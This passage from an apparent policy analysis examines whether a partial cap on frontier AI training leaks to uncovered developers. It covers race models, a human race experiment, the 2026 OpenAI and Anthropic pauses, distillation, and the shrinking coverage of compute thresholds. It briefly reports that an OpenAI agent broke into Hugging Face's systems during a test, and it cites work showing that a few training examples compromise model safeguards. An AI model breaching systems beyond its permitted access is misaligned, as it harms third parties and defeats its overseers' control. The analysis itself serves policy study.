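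The model also leaves out foreign competitors and the flow of money. Customers' fees do not affect the payoff, and every laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever it does. A restrained laboratory therefore cannot lose chips, staff or investors to its rivals, as Karnofsky expects it would after a unilateral pause. The model shows that rivals need not speed up when their odds of winning improve, but it can't show what they would do if they also had more money.

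The laboratories in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep to it, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any moment. Gan's laboratories keep their discoveries private, but Gan finds that if they all published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. In practice, publication comes late, leaves out some research and helps foreign rivals.

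### The number of competitors

Gan's probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The firms in their model divide limited resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed rather than safety.

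They also identify a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms keep racing even then, because a firm that left would still suffer if a competitor caused a catastrophe, while staying in gives it a chance of winning.

This matters because a partial cap can change how many firms are in contention. If it takes one firm out of a close race, the rest have fewer rivals to beat. If it holds back a clear leader, several followers may come within reach of first place, and the model suggests that this more crowded race would be more dangerous.

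In the model, firms with more resources always reach AGI sooner, so money that moves from covered developers to their rivals speeds the rivals up. If there are few firms, they spend enough of the extra money on safety to make AGI less dangerous when it arrives, but if there are many, the extra money makes it more dangerous.

In this model too, a company that convincingly commits to greater caution should lead its competitors to slow down, and all of them can end up better off, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. Rivals who suspect that the company is still racing in secret have no reason to slow down. The researchers think a government project that put safety first could have the same effect on private firms as a cautious company would.

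### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make a firm wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when two firms release their AI systems, rather than how much they train. Each firm can release its system now or test it first and decide later. An early release wins a larger share of the market, but the system might be unsafe, and the firm pays only part of the damage. A release also reveals whether the system is safe, and because the two firms use similar methods, each learns something about its own system from the other's release.

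A firm may therefore want its rival to take the risk first. The firms release earlier than would maximise their joint profit when the systems are fairly unlikely to be unsafe, and later than would maximise it when the danger is somewhat greater. If the danger is high enough, neither releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. Choi and colleagues also describe races driven by the fear of missing out, in which each firm releases early only because it expects the other to.

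A rule that delays one of the two firms could either speed up or slow down the other. Where firms learn more from their own tests than from watching a competitor, a rival's early release gives a firm more reason to hurry, so delaying the rival should lead the uncovered firm to slow down. Where tests are poor and the systems are very similar, the uncovered firm may have been waiting to learn from the covered one. The rule removes that option, so the uncovered firm might release first. Better safety testing could therefore reduce leakage as well as catch dangerous systems.

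### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building AI whatever the other does. A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that this description fits only if the danger is small.

The essay considers two sides with an equal chance of building superhuman AI first. The winner gains W, and the loser loses the same amount. There is a probability q that the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both sides D. If neither builds, nothing changes. These assumptions give each side the following payoffs:

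| | The other side pauses | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q) × W − q × D |
| Build | (1 − q) × W − q × D | −q × D |

If the other side builds, building is always better than pausing. If the other side pauses, building is better only when q, the probability of losing control, is below W ÷ (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control. If that harm is nine times the value of winning, the threshold is 10 per cent. When q is 5 per cent, building while the other side pauses gains 0.5W, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When q is 20 per cent, it loses 1.0W, so each side prefers to pause as long as the other does.

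Game theorists call this second game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, one where both sides pause and one where both build. The main obstacle to a joint pause is then uncertainty about whether the other side will pause too, because neither wants to be the only one that stops.

The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual restraint could work only if the probability of doom were well above 50 per cent. Under the formula, the threshold reaches 50 per cent only if losing control of AI is no worse than losing the race, and most people would consider it much worse. But a reader pointed out that some leaders may expect advanced AI to save them from ageing and death, which would make winning far more valuable to them and raise the threshold.

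The two sides may also disagree about the danger. In the example, a developer that puts q at 2 per cent will keep building even if its rival puts it at 20 per cent. If the benefit of winning the race exceeds the harm of losing it, both sides may prefer a race to a joint pause when the danger is low. Karnofsky holds a similar view of some of Anthropic's competitors.

In a stag hunt between two developers, if one verifiably pauses, the other no longer has a reason to build, so leakage would be strongly negative. A third developer who kept building would restore that reason. The result also assumes that developers can only build or pause. In Gan's model, laboratories can go slightly faster, and each would gain by doing so if all were moving at the pace set by the common rule. A voluntary agreement would therefore break down in that model, despite the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe.

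### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each acting for a company in a technology race. Each round, they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

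If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round, so players could not plan around a known last round.

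The winner could lose everything, with a probability proportional to the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

These rules make it tempting to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe finish level with 59 units each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright. Even in the 90 per cent group, the player's chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so they can expect about 99 units. But if both players in that group choose Unsafe every time, each can expect only about 7 units.

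After the opening round, players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time on average, with 64 per cent in the lowest-risk group and 56 per cent in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in Unsafe play between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, though they had predicted less at 90. Players' willingness to take gambles, which they measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

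They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponents. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly even race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. So restraint by one player went with restraint by the other, which is the pattern negative leakage would produce.

The evidence that falling behind leads to risk-taking is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step behind was associated with about 34 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' opening choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated relationship was reversed, with those who were ahead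 slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

Comparing winners with losers does not show how being behind affects a player's next choice either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so winners would be expected to have chosen Unsafe more often whatever the effect of being behind.

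Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game. In the first five rounds, the models' average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 to 83 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 per cent of its decisions when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. For GPT-5.4-nano, the difference was only about 3 percentage points. Telling a model to act as a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one had a much larger effect, raising Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are a poor guide to how real companies behave, and some models may not have followed the game at all. One small model, tested closely, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

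The human experiment also differs from an AI race in ways that matter for leakage. The danger fell only on the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. Players could not gain staff or investors when an opponent slowed down, and they played for only a few pounds. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their results do not show that one player's choice caused the other's next move. At most, the experiment suggests that people often hold back when they can see an opponent holding back.

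### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two leading developers slowed some of their own training. Neither was under a legal cap, but their rivals faced a situation similar to the one a partial cap would create.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 18 August | 30 November |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning for models due for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned reinforcement-learning run, with no end date given at the time | The start of pretraining for the next flagship model, from November to January at the earliest |
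| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Smaller-scale internal research |
| Stated reason | A security incident and signs that a coming model might have critical cyber capabilities | A higher standard of safety and alignment for the next generation of models |

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, the company used the pause to secure its research systems, attack them in further tests and extend its monitoring.

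Anthropic's delay affects an earlier and more expensive stage, when a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress on security by January. He acknowledged that the smaller-scale research would make up for some of the lost time.

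#### What rivals did

Accounts of August differ. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote that the leading edge of the whole industry seemed to have paused, and compared this to a motor race under a caution flag. He added that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

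In November, OpenAI's leaders responded to Anthropic within hours. According to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence but did not announce a matching delay. Their response shows some willingness to discuss joint restraint, but gives little information about how much OpenAI was training.

Siegler's impression would fit negative leakage and PYMNTS's would fit positive leakage, but other events could have produced either. The break-in at Hugging Face gave every developer a reason to check its own systems. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian report based partly on *The Guardian*, mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute had found new violations in tests of models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a week before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had called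 on the leading companies to stop development. The White House was also planning to vet the most advanced models before release. A company that slowed down in August may have been reacting to any of these, and one that sped up may have been following a plan made months earlier.

The Insider reports that OpenAI would not say when its slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace. Without a starting date, nobody can compare rivals' behaviour before and after the slowdown began. New models from Google, xAI or Chinese developers would not show whether those rivals had sped up in response, because most of the training for a model released in August has usually happened before then. Any extra training that a rival began in response would show up in releases much later, if at all.

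Both pauses were also probably too short to change rivals' plans much. In Gan's model, if Anthropic's six-week pause delayed its arrival by six weeks, its chance of winning a three-way race would fall from 33 to about 31 per cent. OpenAI's two-week pause would lower its chance by less than one percentage point. Rivals would hardly alter a year's investment for so small a change in their chances, so even a careful study might find no response and still reveal little about how they would respond to a pause of a year or more.

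Funding might have mattered more, but Anthropic's delay does not test that either. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay. Because the sale came first, it does not show whether investors would abandon a developer that had paused, and it left Anthropic unusually able to afford a pause. A smaller company that needed to raise money during a pause would be a harder test.

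Better evidence from a future pause would have to come from inside the rival companies. Amodei has proposed a law that would place independent assessors in AI companies and give them the same access as employees. The assessors could compare the training that rivals had planned before the pause with the training they did once it began, if the law let assessors examine training schedules as well as safety practices.

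## Whether uncovered developers depend on covered ones

A rival may want to take over work that a cap has stopped but be unable to, because it relied on the capped developer for much of its knowledge. Restraining leaders then slows followers too, and leakage is negative. Followers that mostly make their own discoveries can carry on and eventually overtake the leaders.

The question matters most for Chinese developers, who would be outside any American cap. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

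### How a leader's work reaches others

Some of what uncovered developers use from covered ones is published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and every large developer now uses it.

When a developer releases a model's weights, others get the result of a training run without paying for it. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that organisations without the chips to train a large model can download a smaller one and adapt it on ordinary servers. They would still have the weights if training were capped later.

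Followers can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent as much training compute. The 3 per cent doesn't include the compute used to train the original model.

Uncovered developers can also gain knowledge by hiring people from covered ones. An engineer who has managed a very large training run knows which approaches failed, and companies seldom publish their failures. There is little data on such hiring. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) cites the Index's finding that the migration of AI specialists to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent, but this doesn't show how many people have taken experience from American laboratories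 to Chinese ones.

A leading developer shows others what is possible even when it reveals nothing about its methods. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares two cases. More than a year passed before an open-weight model, Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4. But the first highly capable open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had not published its full method, but others now knew that the approach worked and was worth paying for. DeepSeek may also have been working on the idea already, so the short interval only suggests that o1-preview's release helped.

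A cap on leaders would affect these channels at different speeds. Papers and weights already published would remain available. Followers could keep distilling the leaders' existing models, but would eventually have no better ones to learn from.

### The case for acting alone

The essay *America First* appeared in 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. It describes a tension between two common claims. The first is that a slowdown would require China's agreement, because China would otherwise overtake the United States. The second, made by some of the same people, is that Chinese developers progress by copying American models. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might be enough to slow both countries. The essay suggests that American restraint could be nearly as effective as global action and much faster to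 arrange.

The author calls this speculation and admits that the evidence is mostly a few social media posts. Testing the argument would require a measure of how much of each new foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones, and no such measure exists.

The argument depends on what American companies release as well as what they train. The author imagines companies delaying the release of new capabilities while still making progress internally, which would deprive followers of material and preserve the American lead. Such a delay would not reduce the danger from training runs or from models that a company uses only internally. A cap on training would reduce that danger, but it would affect followers later, once the leaders had released the models they had already trained.

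When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it argued that less careful developers might continue without it. It also says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Both claims can be true, since the less careful developers could be American. But if distillation is as important as Anthropic says, a slowdown by all the leading American companies would deprive Chinese developers of one of their main advantages. Anthropic sells the models that others imitate, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise distillation.

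#### The case against

Chinese developers also do their own research. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan described their work on storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run. American companies do this too, but Chan says that efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity. He lists distillation as another way to make up for scarce compute. *America First* also acknowledges that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now rely on, so knowledge flows in both directions.

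A shortage of chips limits what followers can do with their own ideas. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

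China's own factories could slowly narrow this gap. The estimate that Tang and Tran cite implies that these factories would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 in 2026. Even 100,000 would be enough for a training run at the American threshold, if a single developer obtained them all and could connect them. A cap on American companies would give Chinese developers time to build up their chip supply and finish absorbing what the leaders had already revealed.

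### How far behind followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Requiring it to have the higher score outright increased the lag to six months.

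The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and because the leading companies do not always release their best models. Open-weight developers perhaps tune their models more aggressively to the public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* likewise finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and poor hosting can make those models look worse than they are.

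Cyber skills are a more direct measure of dangerous ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI ran two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the second, models had to carry out a whole attack in a simulated computer network without help. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because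 it had few such networks.

These tests covered only two recent open-weight models, and AISI may have slightly underestimated them because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose cyber abilities had jumped sharply. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index, which gives some reason for caution about the narrowing gap.

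### Why a lag does not show dependence

A developer six months behind the leader may be copying the leader's work with a six-month delay, or it may be making nearly all its own discoveries but have started later or have fewer chips. These two cases look the same as long as the leader keeps advancing.

A simple model shows how they would differ if the leader stopped. Suppose a follower's progress has two parts, its own research and what it borrows:

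follower's progress per year = own research + k × gap

The gap is the leader's score minus the follower's, and k measures how quickly the follower absorbs what the leader knows. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader. In an invented example, the leader gains 16 points a year and the gap is 8 points, so the lag is six months. A dependent follower has no research of its own and a k of 2. A mostly independent one gains 12 points a year from its own research and has a k of 0.5. Both followers gain 16 points a year and stay 8 points behind until the leader halts completely.

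| | Dependent follower | Mostly independent follower |
|---|---|---|
| Lag before the halt | 6 months | 6 months |
| Progress in the year before the halt | 16 points | 16 points |
| Progress in the first year after it | 6.9 points | 13.1 points |
| Progress in the second year after it | 0.9 points | 12 points |
| Overtakes the leader | Never | After about 7 months |

Both followers slow down, so leakage measured in capability is negative, at about minus 57 per cent and minus 18 per cent in the first year. But only the dependent follower behaves as hoped in *America First*. The other slows somewhat but still takes the lead within the year. Negative leakage therefore doesn't show that acting alone works nearly as well as a global agreement, which would also require followers to have little research of their own.

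The example leaves out any customers, investors and staff a halted leader would lose to its rivals. It also measures capability, whereas a cap limits compute. A follower with less to copy might use just as many chips as before and get less capability from them.

#### What would show it

Changes in what followers can copy would provide better evidence. If a leader withholds a model, or blocks the accounts that others use for distillation, dependent followers should slow down several months later, compared with followers that never used its outputs. Researchers could also compare two small models trained in the same way, except that only one has a leader's outputs in its training data. This would measure the effect of distillation but not of published ideas or the knowledge that staff take with them when they change employers. For a model already on the market, the developer's records of its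 training data would help most, but few companies would hand them over.

It is easier to compare how far followers trail leaders in different subjects. Some companies train their public models to refuse requests for advanced cyberattacks, so imitators have fewer such answers to learn from. If imitation matters, followers should be further behind on cyberattacks than on subjects where the leaders' models answer freely. In one recent test that fits this pattern, AISI and its American counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. But Moonshot may also have had less compute or cared less about these skills, and results from a single model aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

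### When shared technology reverses leakage

Economists have studied a related dependence in carbon leakage. *Spill or leak?* (Gerlagh and Kuik, 2014) considers a limit on carbon emissions that leads firms at home to develop energy-saving methods, which firms abroad then copy. It finds that moderate copying can make leakage negative, meaning that emissions abroad fall too.

In the working paper *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers* (2007), the limit makes fuel cheaper abroad, as in other simulations, but it also makes energy more expensive at home, which encourages methods that use less of it. When these methods spread, foreign firms need less fuel for the same output. Leakage is negative if the saving from better methods outweighs the extra burning caused by cheaper fuel.

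The result depends on γ, the share of firms' shift away from fuel that comes from new technology. The rest comes from using more of other inputs, such as labour and machines, with existing technology. In a simulation of the Kyoto Protocol in which technology did not spread between countries, leakage was 13.8 per cent if the United States and Australia took part and 16.8 per cent if they did not. When new technology spread freely, leakage fell to zero once γ reached 20 to 30 per cent, and was negative at higher values. It fell further if technology flowed only from rich countries to poorer ones.

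China and India initially accounted for about half the leakage. Their emissions responded unusually strongly to new technology and began to fall before total leakage turned negative. So the countries most likely to take up displaced production may also be the ones where copying new technology matters most.

But copying doesn't always make leakage negative. In one of Gerlagh and Kuik's worked examples, fuel producers cut output by 2 per cent when the price falls by 1 per cent, and leakage is negative if γ is above 28 per cent. If producers cut output by only 0.1 per cent, γ would have to exceed 500 per cent, which is impossible because it is a share. The simulation also assumes that technology crosses borders freely and does not measure how freely it does so.

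Knowledge that spreads from covered AI developers could make uncovered work more or less dangerous, depending on the type of knowledge. A cap on compute gives covered developers a reason to look for methods that need less of it, just as a carbon limit gives firms a reason to save energy. Energy-saving methods reduce emissions when they spread abroad, but compute-saving methods would help uncovered developers train more capable models on the chips they already have. The danger could then grow even if leakage, measured in compute, were zero. If covered developers instead published better safety methods, uncovered work could become less dangerous.

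### How a fixed threshold loses coverage

Better methods also weaken a compute threshold without leakage, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability while the threshold stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimates algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of roughly two to six each year. The table applies several rates of improvement to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the American threshold.

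| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

At a threefold gain, a developer could reproduce the capability in two years with a training run just above the European threshold. At a tenfold gain, it would need less compute than the Allen Institute used for OLMo 2 32B.

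The threshold would still cover the largest new runs, whose compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But as today's frontier abilities take less compute to reproduce, more of the runs that produce them would fall below the threshold. If those abilities are dangerous in themselves, the rule would miss a growing share of dangerous runs.

Something like this has already happened at the lower European threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher on Epoch's index with about a sixth of that compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two models in AISI's cyber tests, took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

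*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore concludes that monitoring must cover more compute over time, or a large amount from the start. If efficiency triples every year, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by three every year to keep covering the same capability, and would therefore have to monitor more developers, including smaller ones. Even lowering the threshold this way would miss some dangerous changes. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples and less than 20 cents of computing were enough to compromise a model's safeguards.

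#### Why the estimates of efficiency differ

Epoch AI's survey of the literature found estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 300 a year. Its author's best guess is a factor of about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three widely quoted figures that fall in a much narrower range, with the compute needed halving every six to eight months.

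Part of the disagreement comes from thin data. Many companies keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks last long enough to compare old models with new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found efficiency gains of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but it calls this method quite unreliable. A single pair of models can mislead. In Epoch's figures, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with an estimated eleventh of the compute. Taken alone, this pair would imply a gain of well over a hundredfold a year, but Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative.

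Researchers also measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3 a year when the analysis included only open models, to exclude the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. These figures cover the cost of running models, not training them. Estimates for training often leave out much of the progress in reinforcement learning and other later stages.

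The most relevant rate for leakage is how quickly a follower can reproduce a new leading capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability, and estimates that this falls 60-fold a year on a weighted average. In a comment on the paper, a reader objects that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers used enormous compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily match them with less. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure the best methods available. But a regulator who wants to know how soon others can match a record-breaking run still needs to count wasteful runs, because some record-breaking runs will be wasteful.

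The efficiency gain from an innovation can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer. Epoch reports from the same experiments that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If today's innovations behave in the same way, small developers will gain less from them than the headline rates suggest, and a threshold will lose coverage more slowly. But the experiments used runs far smaller than modern ones, so applying the results to the frontier requires a very long extrapolation.

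At a threefold yearly efficiency gain, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute would need 25 months to match the leader, yet the measured lags are four to seven months. Some of the difference could come from followers' own efficiency research, tuning to benchmarks, or putting a larger share of their compute into training runs. Some could also come from distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one. In that case, part of the measured efficiency gain would depend on leaders' larger models, and a cap that stopped leaders from training them could slow the gains that make its compute threshold less effective over time.

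## When a rule must cover every developer

A cap that doesn't cover one capable developer may remove most of the danger or almost none of it, depending on how the risks from separate developers combine.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Economists first worked this out for public goods, such as clean air, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, objected that economists had traditionally treated the supply of a public good as the sum of what each person contributes. He described two other rules that matter in practice. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n people, the supply X is:

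sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁ to xₙ

best shot: X = the largest of x₁ to xₙ

For example, if each landowner on an island builds a section of the sea wall, the lowest section determines how well the wall protects everyone.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) applied these ideas to problems between countries. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) lists examples from his work, including asteroids, polio and climate change. One country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Polio can spread again from the last country that has it, so eradication depends on the country that does least. Limiting climate change depends on the combined efforts of all countries.

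The risks from AI developers can combine in the same ways, except that the total is now a harm.

| How risks combine | AI risk of this kind | Developer it matters most to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Everyday fraud and spam, produced with many different models | The one whose models add the most harm |
| Best shot | Loss of control over the most advanced system | The most advanced |
| Weakest link | Theft or release of a dangerous model by any one developer | The least careful |

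The best-shot rule helps with asteroids because one country's effort is enough, but it works against everyone when the technology is dangerous, since a single developer can advance the frontier while all the others hold back. Barrett has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, meaning agreements about what states should not do. A cap on training is one such agreement.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested how people behave under each rule. Free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution decides the outcome, so nobody can rely on others to make up for contributing less. This finding is mildly encouraging for agreements that need everyone's restraint, but it assumes that everyone wants the outcome,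 and a developer that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to hold back.

The same harm can fall under different rules depending on who causes it. A casual fraudster uses whatever model is at hand, so better safeguards at most companies prevent most of this fraud. Someone determined to build a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so improving the others may do little to stop them.

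### Ten developers

Suppose each of ten developers has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. If the chances are independent, so that a disaster at one developer makes a disaster at another neither more nor less likely, the total probability is:

1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3 per cent

If the tenth developer is careless and has a 20 per cent chance instead, the total is:

1 − 0.98^9 × 0.80 = 33.3 per cent

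| Who stops | All ten at 2% | Nine at 2%, the tenth at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.3% | 33.3% |
| The first nine | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| Only the tenth | 16.6% | 16.6% |

Covering nine of the ten developers helps in both cases, but when the tenth is careless, covering it alone reduces the risk more than covering the other nine.

Cumulative hazards can be added exactly, unlike independent probabilities. They are about 0.020 for each careful developer and 0.223 for the careless one, so the nine careful developers account for about 45 per cent of the total hazard, even though they are 90 per cent of the firms.

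A much lower leakage rate can cancel the benefit when the uncovered developer is careless. If all ten developers do the same amount of work, the careless one is about eleven times as dangerous per unit of work, so a leakage rate of 9 per cent would cancel the gain from stopping the other nine. If the tenth developer were as careful as the rest, the leakage rate would have to reach 100 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption, because developers use similar methods and may share blind spots. In the extreme case, they all use one method, which has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous no matter who uses it. The total risk with ten developers is then only 2 per cent, but stopping nine of them does not reduce it, because the tenth will use the same method. Real developers probably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme.

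### Delay instead of prevention

The length of time also matters. If the probabilities in the example are yearly and nothing else changes, ten developers including the careless one have a 98 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, and the careless one alone has an 89 per cent chance. Stopping the other nine makes an early catastrophe less likely, but it lowers the ten-year risk by only about nine percentage points.

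Delay is also the main benefit if the danger begins at a particular level of ability and someone will eventually reach it. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the followers are and how much they rely on the leader's work.

In the earlier example, the leader gained 16 points of capability a year and the follower was 8 points, or six months, behind. The next table shows how much later the first developer reaches the dangerous level if the leader stops for good today. Each follower kept pace with the leader before the halt and has only its own research to build on after overtaking the leader.

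| Follower's own research per year | Delay if the leader was one year from danger | Delay if the leader was two years from danger |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 points | 11 months | 15 months |
| 4 points | 47 months | 83 months |
| None | Indefinite | Indefinite |

A follower that borrows nothing from the leader reaches the danger six months later than the leader would have, however far away the danger is. The more a follower depends on the leader, the longer the delay.

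Leakage shortens the delay. If customers, investors and staff move to the independent follower and it speeds up from 16 to 20 points a year, the delay falls to about two months if the danger was one year away, and to zero if it was two years away. At 24 points a year, the follower would reach the more distant level four months before the leader would have.

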